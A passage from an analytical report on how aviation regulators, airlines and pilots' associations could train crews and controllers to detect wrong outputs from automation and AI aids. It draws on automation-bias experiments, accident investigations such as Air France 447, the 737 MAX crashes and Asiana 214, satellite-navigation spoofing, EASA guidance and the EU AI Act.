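But pilots and controllers often have better evidence to check against. They can use a radio beam or a radar display to spot a wrong output within seconds, whereas a doctor with a written case may have to reason through the whole diagnosis again. Where such evidence is available, training may work better than it did in these trials.

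**Licensed experts** resist wrong advice better than novices, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

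| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled accuracy in the last column, but the most experienced radiologists were still wrong more often than right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage from experience in education. When the AI gave a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Airlines should therefore not assume that experienced captains can skip the training, particularly if the aid gives written reasoning.

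These trials mostly measured people working alone, not crews of two. In principle, a second pilot provides a check that the doctors and students lacked. In Skitka's experiment, however, pairs of students followed as many wrong directives as individuals did. Jones and colleagues also found that participants trusted advice from a language model more than advice from another person (83% against 65%), though the human advisers were other participants rather than trained colleagues. If something similar happens in a cockpit, a captain could accept the aid's confident explanation over a first officer's correct objection. A useful exercise would show the aid's wrong advice to only one pilot at first, let the other form a view from the instruments, and then test how they settle the disagreement.

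**Rare errors** make the results hardest to apply. The aids in the trials with inserted or planned errors were typically wrong about a third to a half of the time, and training that pays off at that rate can be costly when errors are rare. The French pupils' results can illustrate this if a poor prompt stands in for a wrong output. The workshop raised the share of bad prompts they rejected by 15.2 percentage points and the share of good ones by 4.8. Applied to 1,000 outputs, those changes would mean:

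| Share of outputs that are wrong | Extra errors caught | Extra correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 76 | 24 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.3 | 48 |

At the second rate, the trained person would reject about 160 more correct outputs for every extra error caught. This calculation favors training because it assumes that people stay equally alert when errors are rare. A course for pilots or controllers has to keep the rate of wrongful rejections far lower than it was in the school trial. A test in which half the outputs contain errors would barely show whether the course had done so.

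Aviation has a clear advantage in simulator practice. Jones and colleagues found that people learned about an assistant's reliability only when someone told them the right answer, and normal work often provides no such feedback. A controller who rejects good advice and solves the conflict another way never finds out that the advice was good. A simulator can replay the conflict, follow the advice and show the controller that the aircraft would have stayed apart.

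## What accidents and in-service events show

Accident investigators study flights in which the danger was real and nobody had planned the error. Their reports can show that a crew failed to recognise a false output or recover from it, and under what conditions. They cannot show how often crews catch such errors, because investigators rarely examine flights that land safely. They also cannot prove that different training would have saved the aircraft, since nobody can repeat the flight with a better-trained crew. The three accident cases below involved conventional automation, not machine learning.

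Airlines' own records miss events too. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots filed nine safety reports about unreliable airspeed on the airline's long-haul Airbus fleet. After a similar failure led to a crash, Air France searched its flight recordings and found six more cases with no safety report. Errors by an AI aid could be even harder to count, because a pilot who rejects a bad suggestion has little reason to report it.

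### Air France 447: a false speed and a true warning

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation authority, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

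The crew noticed the false speed quickly. Within 11 seconds, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". He also saw from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing, and told his colleague to descend. They had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of a continuous stall warning. The main failures came after detection, when the pilots did not work out what was happening or keep the aircraft level.

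The stall warning was correct and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. BEA suggests several reasons. Another alarm had sounded for most of the previous 46 seconds. The pilot flying may have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, or that its computers would still prevent a stall, although it had lost that protection when the airspeed readings failed.

The pilot also had misleading guidance from the flight director, a pair of bars that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back and indicated a climb, which BEA thinks he probably followed. This is the part of the accident most like a wrong output from an AI aid, because the bars looked normal and appeared in their usual place.

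Later the warning became misleading. It stopped when the airflow readings became too extreme for the system to accept as valid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one of them only four months earlier. But the exercise differed from the accident in almost every cue:

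| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud |
| Flight controls | Normal | Degraded, without stall protection |
| Alarms and messages | None | Autopilot alarm, stall warnings, another continuous alarm and a string of messages |
| Preparation | A briefing on this failure | None |

The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the crew did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure they had learned. The flight in effect tested whether their training transferred to a different situation, and the result is consistent with simulator experiments in which pilots struggled with familiar stall procedures in unexpected conditions. It shows that completing an exercise is weak evidence of readiness for a different version of the same fault, though one failure does not prove that the exercise was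 useless.

BEA also studied 13 earlier airspeed failures on the same family of aircraft. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, but BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The 13 crews mostly coped by holding a steady attitude or descending.

In a wider set of 17 events, some crews said they had ignored the procedure because its title referred to doubtful airspeed, and they were certain the airspeed reading was wrong. An instructor who writes a procedure for AI failures should therefore name it after what the pilot will see.

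BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training and simulators. Regulators have since required airline pilots to practise *upset prevention and recovery*, which covers stalls and extreme attitudes. BEA accepted that airlines could not rehearse every form of airspeed failure. It wanted crews to practise calling for the procedure until they did so automatically when they noticed an anomaly, whatever the cause.

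### The 737 MAX: an output from a system that pilots did not know about

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian investigators' page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

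Both aircraft had MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to a stall. A summary of the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), states that MCAS on the Lion Air flight relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. The false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

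The pilots had some evidence that a sensor was wrong. According to the accident archive BAAA, such a fault can shake the control column on one side only and set off alerts that the left and right readings of speed, height or airflow angle differ. But those alerts concern instruments, and the main danger came from MCAS, a function the pilots had never heard of and could not have learned about from general practice in checking. The Indonesian report, as quoted by The Independent, found that the absence of MCAS from manuals and training "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems".

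The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, helped the crew deal with it. He may have succeeded partly because he was not busy flying. But the crew's written report of the defect was incomplete, and the airline did not fix the fault before the next flight. Trainees who catch an AI error therefore also need practice in describing it, so that the next crew is prepared for it.

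After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions on how to stop the repeated commands. Ethiopian Airlines therefore had written guidance before the second accident, so lack of information does not fully explain it. Written guidance does not give crews practice in handling the failure.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once on a false reading and never overpowers the pilot's controls. It also revised its manuals and training, and regulators required simulator sessions before pilots flew the aircraft again. The redesign was meant to make the original failure impossible, so later safe flights are weak evidence of the training's value.

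### Asiana 214: automatic speed control that was not active

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The crew expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed. During the approach, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated this function, and the autothrottle went into a mode called HOLD, which left the throttles at idle. The crew had to notice that the autothrottle was no longer maintaining their speed, rather than spot a false number. The evidence was the falling airspeed, the position of the throttles and the word HOLD on the display.

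The NTSB presentation on the final approach shows the aircraft crossing the correct descent path at about 500 feet while sinking at 1,200 feet per minute. At that rate, the pilots had only 25 seconds before reaching the ground. Neither pilot made the usual callout at 500 feet, when a crew should confirm that the approach is stable. The monitoring pilot said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, and added power too late.

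How the pilots used the two flight director switches also mattered. Some 777 pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off and then one back on. If both had been off at the same moment on this flight, the autothrottle would have started controlling speed again, but they never were. Boeing's manuals did not describe the habit, so pilots could have used it for years without knowing that it sometimes protected them.

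Experience on the aircraft did not guarantee that pilots understood its automation either. The pilot flying had 33 hours on the 777, but his instructor had 3,200, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. At the NTSB's hearing, board member Robert Sumwalt said other airlines had told him that HOLD was not well understood. An investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic since the early 1980s. Both could be right, because pilots can use a system for decades without encountering a situation that exposes a misunderstanding.

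The NTSB listed Boeing's poor documentation of the 777's automation among the contributing factors. It called for better training on that automation and for more manual flying at Asiana. An exercise for this kind of error should also have an aid stop working without warning during an approach and record how long the crew takes to notice.

### Satellite navigation: false warnings in service now

Interference with satellite navigation exposes crews on real flights to plausible false outputs. *Jamming* blocks the satellite signals, while *spoofing* imitates them so that the aircraft computes a wrong position or time. In its July 2026 bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, EASA reports that interference has become more severe, intense and sophisticated. It particularly affects areas around conflict zones, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the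 Middle East and the Baltic. EASA describes a trend but gives no rate per flight, so the bulletin does not show what share of false outputs crews catch.

Jamming is usually obvious because systems lose their signal. Spoofing is harder to detect, and no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two. A single false position can shift the map, corrupt the position the aircraft broadcasts to controllers, and trigger a "PULL UP" terrain warning when no ground is near. A false time can upset the fuel calculation or cause the aircraft to discard messages from controllers.

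Two displays that rely on the same satellite signal may agree and both be wrong. EASA advises pilots to check their position against radio beacons on the ground, and satellite time against another clock. Controllers need a similar check, such as radar that does not depend on the aircraft's own broadcast.

Some crews have responded to false terrain warnings with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers. EASA described such cases in July 2024 and still lists them in the 2026 bulletin. These climbs may take the aircraft into another's path, and a false "PULL UP" warning can displace a real traffic alert because it takes priority.

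The opposite danger is that crews learn to ignore warnings. In the simulator experiment by Smith and colleagues, some pilots switched off the terrain system after a false alarm. If 99 of every 100 terrain warnings in a region were false, a crew that ignored them all would be right 99 times but could hit a hillside on the hundredth. The stall warnings in airspeed events before Air France 447 show how such *wrongful rejection* might develop. Many of those earlier crews thought the warning was inconsistent with their situation, but on flight 447 it was true.

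Crews need a way to tell when they can justify ignoring a terrain warning. At 35,000 feet an aircraft is above every mountain on Earth, so the crew has strong evidence that the warning is false. On an approach through cloud near high ground, they may have no way to check it quickly enough to justify ignoring it. A useful simulator session would include both situations, with true and false warnings that sound identical. EASA notes that some errors appear only later, during the approach, so the session could also include a false warning well after the aircraft leaves the affected area.

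EASA recommends that airlines cover interference in recurrent ground training and that controllers practise recognising its effects. EASA (2026) also highlights new standard phrases for pilots and controllers, developed after work with Eurocontrol. These recommendations are not mandatory. Skitka's experiment gives reason to doubt that explaining spoofing in a classroom will alone make busy crews notice it.

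### Has the new training worked?

The investigators and EASA recommend training but do not measure its effect on how crews handle false outputs. A fall in accidents would not show that the training worked either, because airlines changed their equipment at the same time. After the Air France 447 crash, for example, they replaced the type of probe that had iced up.

The other obstacle is that such events are rare. BEA studied flight 447 and 13 earlier airspeed failures, and only flight 447 ended in a loss of control. The true rate was probably much lower than 1 in 14, since BEA could study only events with good data and many others went unreported. But even if the rate was 1 in 14, airlines would need 41 similar failures in a row without a loss of control to show with 95% confidence that it had fallen below that. Simulator tests can produce that many failures, while airlines work hard to prevent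 them in service.

Flight recordings are a better measure of training's effect than accidents. An airline could compare how far trained and untrained crews deviate from their assigned altitude after a false warning, and how soon they tell the controller. EASA already recommends using flight data to identify interference. The comparison would need to account for differences in routes and aircraft, since both affect the warnings a crew receives.

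### Machine-learned aids

Few machine-learned aids are used in cockpits and control rooms, so the closest large record of failures in service comes from cars. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a fatal 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. US regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

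In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts through a software update. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they could skip. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Unlike pilots, drivers are not tested on the system before they use it, so these crashes are better evidence of what happens when people are left untrained than of the limits of training. They do confirm that trained AI models can fail in ordinary light and that alerts alone do not keep everyone watching.

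The closest aviation example is a simulator study. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues recruited 23 pilots to fly a small aircraft from a hot, high mountain airport in conditions based on real accidents. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model with access to aviation documents. The other had LISA, an assistant that compared the aircraft's state with past accidents and offered information unprompted.

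| | Language model | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely over the mountains on a second flight | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the language model. They cannot show that the model made pilots worse overall, because nobody flew without an assistant. LISA also had an advantage, because its designers built it from the same kind of accident records that the test was built from.

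The only sign of the weak engine was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Better answers from the language model would not have helped a pilot who missed this reading, because the model answered questions but did not monitor the engine, and the pilot had no reason to ask about it.

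## What regulators require and what the professions ask for

Regulators can make training a condition of keeping a licence, whereas accident investigators can only recommend it. At present, the binding rules on simulator training cover older kinds of failure, and the documents on AI failures are mostly guidance or drafts. Guidance mainly tells companies what EASA will look for when they apply for approval, and airlines can wait to see how the drafts turn out.

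### Simulator training that the law already requires

Regulators already require airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and extreme attitudes. US rules also require them to fly by hand in a simulator with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the events leading to the crash of Air France 447. In European evidence-based training, in-seat instruction lets pilots practise taking over from a colleague who is making mistakes. European licensing rules for controllers require refresher courses to cover abnormal and emergency situations, which controllers normally practise in a simulator.

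A training manager could put a wrong AI output into any of these sessions without a new law, but is not required to. The usual exercises, such as an engine failure or a lost radio, are a poor substitute. These failures soon become obvious, so trainees get no practice in checking an output that looks normal.

### What EASA's guidance says about AI failures

According to EASA's 2024 guidance, AI systems may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and users may not be trained to recognise and respond to cascading failures, in which one error leads to others.

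Suppose a prediction tool overestimates how fast an aircraft will climb. A conflict tool that uses the prediction gives no alert, and an advice tool that uses both recommends clearing the aircraft straight to its cruising level. The controller sees three consistent outputs, but all of them depend on the same error. A trainee who has only practised with one failing tool at a time may take the consistency as confirmation.

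EASA expects commission errors to become more likely as aids move from recommending actions (Level 1B) to carrying them out under supervision (2A) and sharing decisions (2B). This is plausible but based on judgement rather than measurement. The Berlin experiment compared three such versions of an aid but had too few students to rank the versions.

The guidance also uses "omission" more narrowly than most researchers do, to mean leaving a task undone in the belief that the AI is doing it. The Asiana crew made a similar mistake with conventional automation when they expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed.

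Much of the guidance on failures concerns system design. EASA wants a system to diagnose its own failure, report what went wrong and propose a solution, which the system can carry out once the user agrees. This helps only if the system detects the failure, and a trained model may not. The user must also check the proposed solution, because it comes from a system that has just failed. An instructor could test whether trainees check the solution by having the system report a real fault and then propose the wrong remedy.

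EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a model's behaviour fully. In such cases, it suggests monitoring the model's outputs and switching to a conventional system when those outputs are unsafe. It also suggests, where relevant, letting users turn the AI function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. Pilots in Smith and colleagues' experiment turned off a function that gave false warnings, and would have missed its true warnings too, so crews need practice in deciding when to turn such functions off.

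One objective is that an AI system should bear "no risk of creating over-reliance". No designer could promise that. In the experiments on training, even the best-prepared groups followed some wrong advice.

### What the guidance asks of training

Training objectives ET-07 and ET-08 in the guidance apply to the company seeking approval for the AI system, while provisions ORG-07 and ORG-08 apply to organisations such as airlines and air traffic control providers. All four call for new skills or changes to training, but none prescribes practice with simulated AI failures. The last two columns of this table are hypothetical and show how much training could vary under these provisions.

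| Provision | What it asks for | A minimal response | A response that includes practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-07 | Identify new competencies that users need, and deal with gaps in training | Add "evaluates AI outputs critically" to a list of skills | Specify which source to check each output against, and test whether trainees check it |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk of de-skilling, and reduce it through training | Schedule more flying or controlling without the aid | Have trainees take over when the aid fails at a busy moment |
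| ORG-07 | Adapt training to AI, including the syllabus | Add a classroom module on how AI works | Add simulator sessions that mix correct and wrong outputs |
| ORG-08 | Ensure that licences and certificates take account of AI | Add questions to a written examination | Include an unannounced wrong output in a practical assessment |

EASA also recommends awareness training for everyone from front-line staff to top management. Its topics include basic AI concepts, human factors, ethics and information security. Instructors, examiners and inspectors should receive it too. An examiner who doesn't know how an aid fails cannot judge whether a pilot handled the failure well. But awareness training resembles the general lessons and briefings that had weak results in experiments.

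The developer has the test results that show where its model performs poorly, but the airline runs the simulator sessions. None of the four provisions requires the developer to give the airline examples of the model's failures, which an instructor would need to build realistic exercises.

In its guidance, EASA also wants organisations to monitor AI systems in service and give users a way to report problems. An airline could turn those reports into exercises, provided pilots report suggestions they rejected as well as errors that caused trouble.

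EASA also proposes *human-AI resource management* as a counterpart to *crew resource management*, the long-established training in how crews communicate, share tasks and make decisions. When an AI system replaces a person, EASA wants operators to review their procedures so that cross-checking is at least as effective as it was between two people.

Regulators could measure performance against that standard in a simulator. An experiment could insert the same errors into flights by ordinary two-person crews and by single pilots with an AI system, then compare how many each group catches. Two people can miss errors too, as pairs did in Skitka's experiment, so the experiment would need to measure how well the two-person crews do rather than assume it.

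### De-skilling is a different problem

People who rarely perform a task may get worse at it, and ET-08 makes this *de-skilling* a regulatory concern. The Berlin students whose aid had acted for them lost some manual skill within hours, and a controller might use an aid for years.

The usual remedy is to practise without the aid, which maintains manual skill but not the habit of checking the aid's output. An airline could therefore meet ET-08 with extra hand-flying and still leave its pilots unprepared for a plausible but false output. Regulators who want both skills need to require practice in checking outputs as well as in manual work.

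### Whether the newer drafts go further

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). The framework is meant to cover the areas of aviation named in the EU's AI Act and could later extend to others. The document that launched the rulemaking lists aircrew, controllers and training organisations among those affected, so the rules could eventually change how people train. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at such a framework across all aviation sectors, with requirements for transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

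The first proposal provides general specifications. A second, planned for 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The second proposal would be the natural place for specific training duties, because pilots and controllers have separate licensing rules. When EASA listed its recent AI work for a conference in September 2026, it included the first proposal but not the second.

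EASA published a draft update to its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft adds AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers Level 3 systems, whose supervisor, if there is one, may be remote. Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions practice with failing aids. Such practice would matter even more for a remote supervisor, who may have to step in without having followed the situation closely.

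EASA's September paper says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that a workable human role includes training, alerting, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask developers whether the role they expect of a person is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A developer could answer with a written argument, but a simulator test in which the aid goes wrong would be much better evidence.

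The paper also proposes that some AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. This is reasonable when the verification works, but if it depends on a person, a regulator should ask how often that person catches errors. Many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been told to check every one.

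EASA presented this paper to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific as one approach among several, and said they need not copy it. The paper does not commit the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. In the United States, the FAA expects staff to review every suggestion from SMART, so traffic managers have the same verification task.

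### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act is binding law, and its article on human oversight covers much of what a simulator course would try to teach. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

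These duties do not apply directly to a high-risk AI system in a certified aircraft, because the Act leaves civil aviation to its own safety law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must instead take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the agreed amendments to the Act, says that doing so should not interfere with aviation's existing systems of approval and enforcement. The amendments also extend this arrangement to more articles of aviation law, so that future rules can cover the requirements fully.

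The two laws could still leave training uncovered. NPA 2025-07 responds to the section of the Act that sets design requirements, including human oversight, but the duty to assign that oversight to trained people is in the next section. Aviation rules could therefore ensure that a pilot can override an AI aid, but not that the pilot has practised deciding when to. This gap is narrower than in many industries because pilots and controllers already need licences and recurrent training, but that training need not include AI errors.

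The Act also covers *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough of it. The amended version requires them only to take measures that support its development, partly because lawmakers thought the original duty too burdensome for smaller companies. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

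On a plain reading, the literacy duty covers an airline employee who uses a chatbot in the office, but not a pilot who uses a high-risk AI system in a certified aircraft. Aviation law is supposed to provide stricter training for the pilot instead. So an airline cannot treat a general AI-literacy course as proof that its crews are ready for a failing cockpit aid.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a *safety component*, one of the ways an AI system can become high-risk. A system qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is intended only to assist users, save time or improve efficiency. If a company sells a diversion aid purely as a way to reduce delays, a crew that follows its bad advice towards a thunderstorm is in just as much danger as if it had been sold as a safety tool. Aviation authorities should therefore base training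 for the aid on what happens when it is wrong, not on how its maker describes it.

The amended Act delays the main requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. The timetable for pilots and controllers depends on when the Commission adopts aviation rules.

### What pilots' associations ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out a joint position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025). They ask for AI that presents options, never a single fixed outcome, and shows how it selected them and how confident it is. They say the pilot should choose the option, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

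Some of these demands have better support than others. The results from Tatasciore and colleagues favour showing an aid's reasoning over showing its confidence. Wickens's robotic-arm experiment supports keeping the pilot active, but offering a choice of three airports does little good if the aid used the same outdated weather report for all of them.

The associations want pilots to have *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what a system can and cannot do. They object to regulators treating trust as a goal in itself. They say people working with AI should challenge or "pressure test" its outputs when necessary. They also warn that a system may invent solutions outside the conditions it was designed for without alerting the user.

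All this suggests a need for practice with wrong outputs. In their section on training, they recommend training in critical thinking, decisions under stress, and the use of intuition and creativity, but not exercises in which an AI aid fails. An instructor would still have to turn these broad aims into observable behaviour, such as a pilot comparing an outline with the radio beam before following it.

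The associations consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or trace how the systems reach decisions. But EASA would allow some such systems with extra safeguards.

A strict ban would rule out many machine-learned aids, including some that perform well. EASA's approach would let aviation use them, but it relies more heavily on monitoring, backup systems and people who can recognise a bad output. If regulators adopt it, they have more reason to require practice with failures, because pilots will not always be able to catch an error by examining the model's reasoning.

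Pilots' concerns about data also affect how an airline could run such exercises. ECA and IFALPA accept that eye tracking can reveal where a pilot's attention goes, but they want its use to be voluntary and never punitive. Eye tracking could help an instructor tell whether a trainee who missed an error didn't look at an instrument or looked but misunderstood it. If an airline used the recordings for discipline, pilots might stop cooperating and the airline could lose the honest reports it needs. Asking trainees to say aloud what the second source shows gives some of the same information without recording their eyes.

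The associations say that controllers, too, must be able to audit, adjust and challenge AI outputs. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what an AI system showed its user. A record that made this possible would also make simulator debriefs more reliable.

### What training leaders and other professionals say

Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that heads of training, who run courses at flight schools and airlines, want explanations of AI decisions and one consistent process across countries. EASA proposes that explanations be relevant, valid and timely. Some have to come before a decision takes effect, so that an instructor can intervene.

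Much of this seems to concern AI that helps teach or grade trainees, which is different from teaching them to catch an AI aid's mistakes. One session could involve both, if an AI system grades how well a pilot handled another system's error. The instructor would then have to check both systems.

EASA's own survey covers a wider group. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 aviation professionals who had some link to AI. They read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024, so it predates EASA's current guidance and today's AI systems.

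Across all the scenarios and questions, the average rating was 4.4, a little above the middle of the scale. Respondents gave an average of 4.27 for acceptance of an AI system that could start a go-around by itself, and 4.59 for trust that an AI system working with a person could keep traffic as safe as a human controller would. Averages this close to the middle may mean that respondents were unsure, or that enthusiasts and opponents cancelled each other out.

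Respondents were least comfortable with the de-skilling scenario, in which an AI system took over their role in air traffic control. Their average comfort rating was 3.62, just below the middle of the scale. Berlenga writes that respondents were convinced they would lose their skills and be unable to recover manually if the technology failed. The average suggests milder discomfort than that, although some written answers may have been more forceful. The survey measured respondents' fears and did not test whether they had lost any skill.

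The report and EASA's press release (EASA, 2025) both say that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the report's own count is 171 of 231, or 74%. There were eight scenarios, so a person who rejected one does not necessarily oppose AI in general.

When asked which new skills they would need, respondents put knowledge of AI, data and computing first, together with cognitive skills. Some also mentioned dealing with boredom, being assertive and handling AI disruptions. Boredom and assertiveness directly affect whether errors are missed, because a supervisor with little to do may stop checking, and a first officer who notices a wrong output still has to persuade the captain.

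Respondents mostly placed responsibility on organisations. When people and AI work together, 34% said the organisation that deploys the system should be responsible, and 13% said its human user should be. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. This seems fair when an employer chooses the tool and sets the workload. But Skitka's results linked feeling relieved of responsibility to more commission errors. Employers who accept more of the blame therefore still need crews to feel that checking is their job.

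These answers are a useful guide to professionals' concerns, but not a representative poll. EASA recruited people through its AI community and online channels, and 76% of respondents worked directly with AI. Most respondents were senior staff, and about 17% worked for national aviation authorities. The summary of participants does not give the number of pilots or controllers, so the results cannot show what either profession thinks.

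### Should regulators prescribe simulated failures?

Regulators have some reason to leave the training method open. EASA's guidance covers systems ranging from cockpit aids to maintenance tools, and a runway detector needs different exercises from a tool that schedules repairs. A fixed list of required AI failures could also become as predictable as the older simulator programmes that evidence-based training replaced. Pilots would learn to expect the same taxiway error each year, and regulators might take years to update the list after a new model began to fail differently.

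If regulators only ask organisations to "adapt the syllabus", the cheapest response is a classroom module. Simulator time is expensive, and if an airline uses it for AI failures, its pilots have less time to practise for engine fires and stalls. An airline that does more than the minimum would also have costs that its competitors avoid.

A regulator could avoid both problems by prescribing a result instead of a scenario. For example, it could require an operator to test a sample of its crews each year with a new kind of wrong output, mixed with correct ones, and report how many wrong outputs the crews caught and how many correct ones they rejected. The operator would choose the failures with the developer's help. To avoid blaming crews for a poor design, the regulator could treat a low catch rate first as a reason to examine the aid, the workload and the course.
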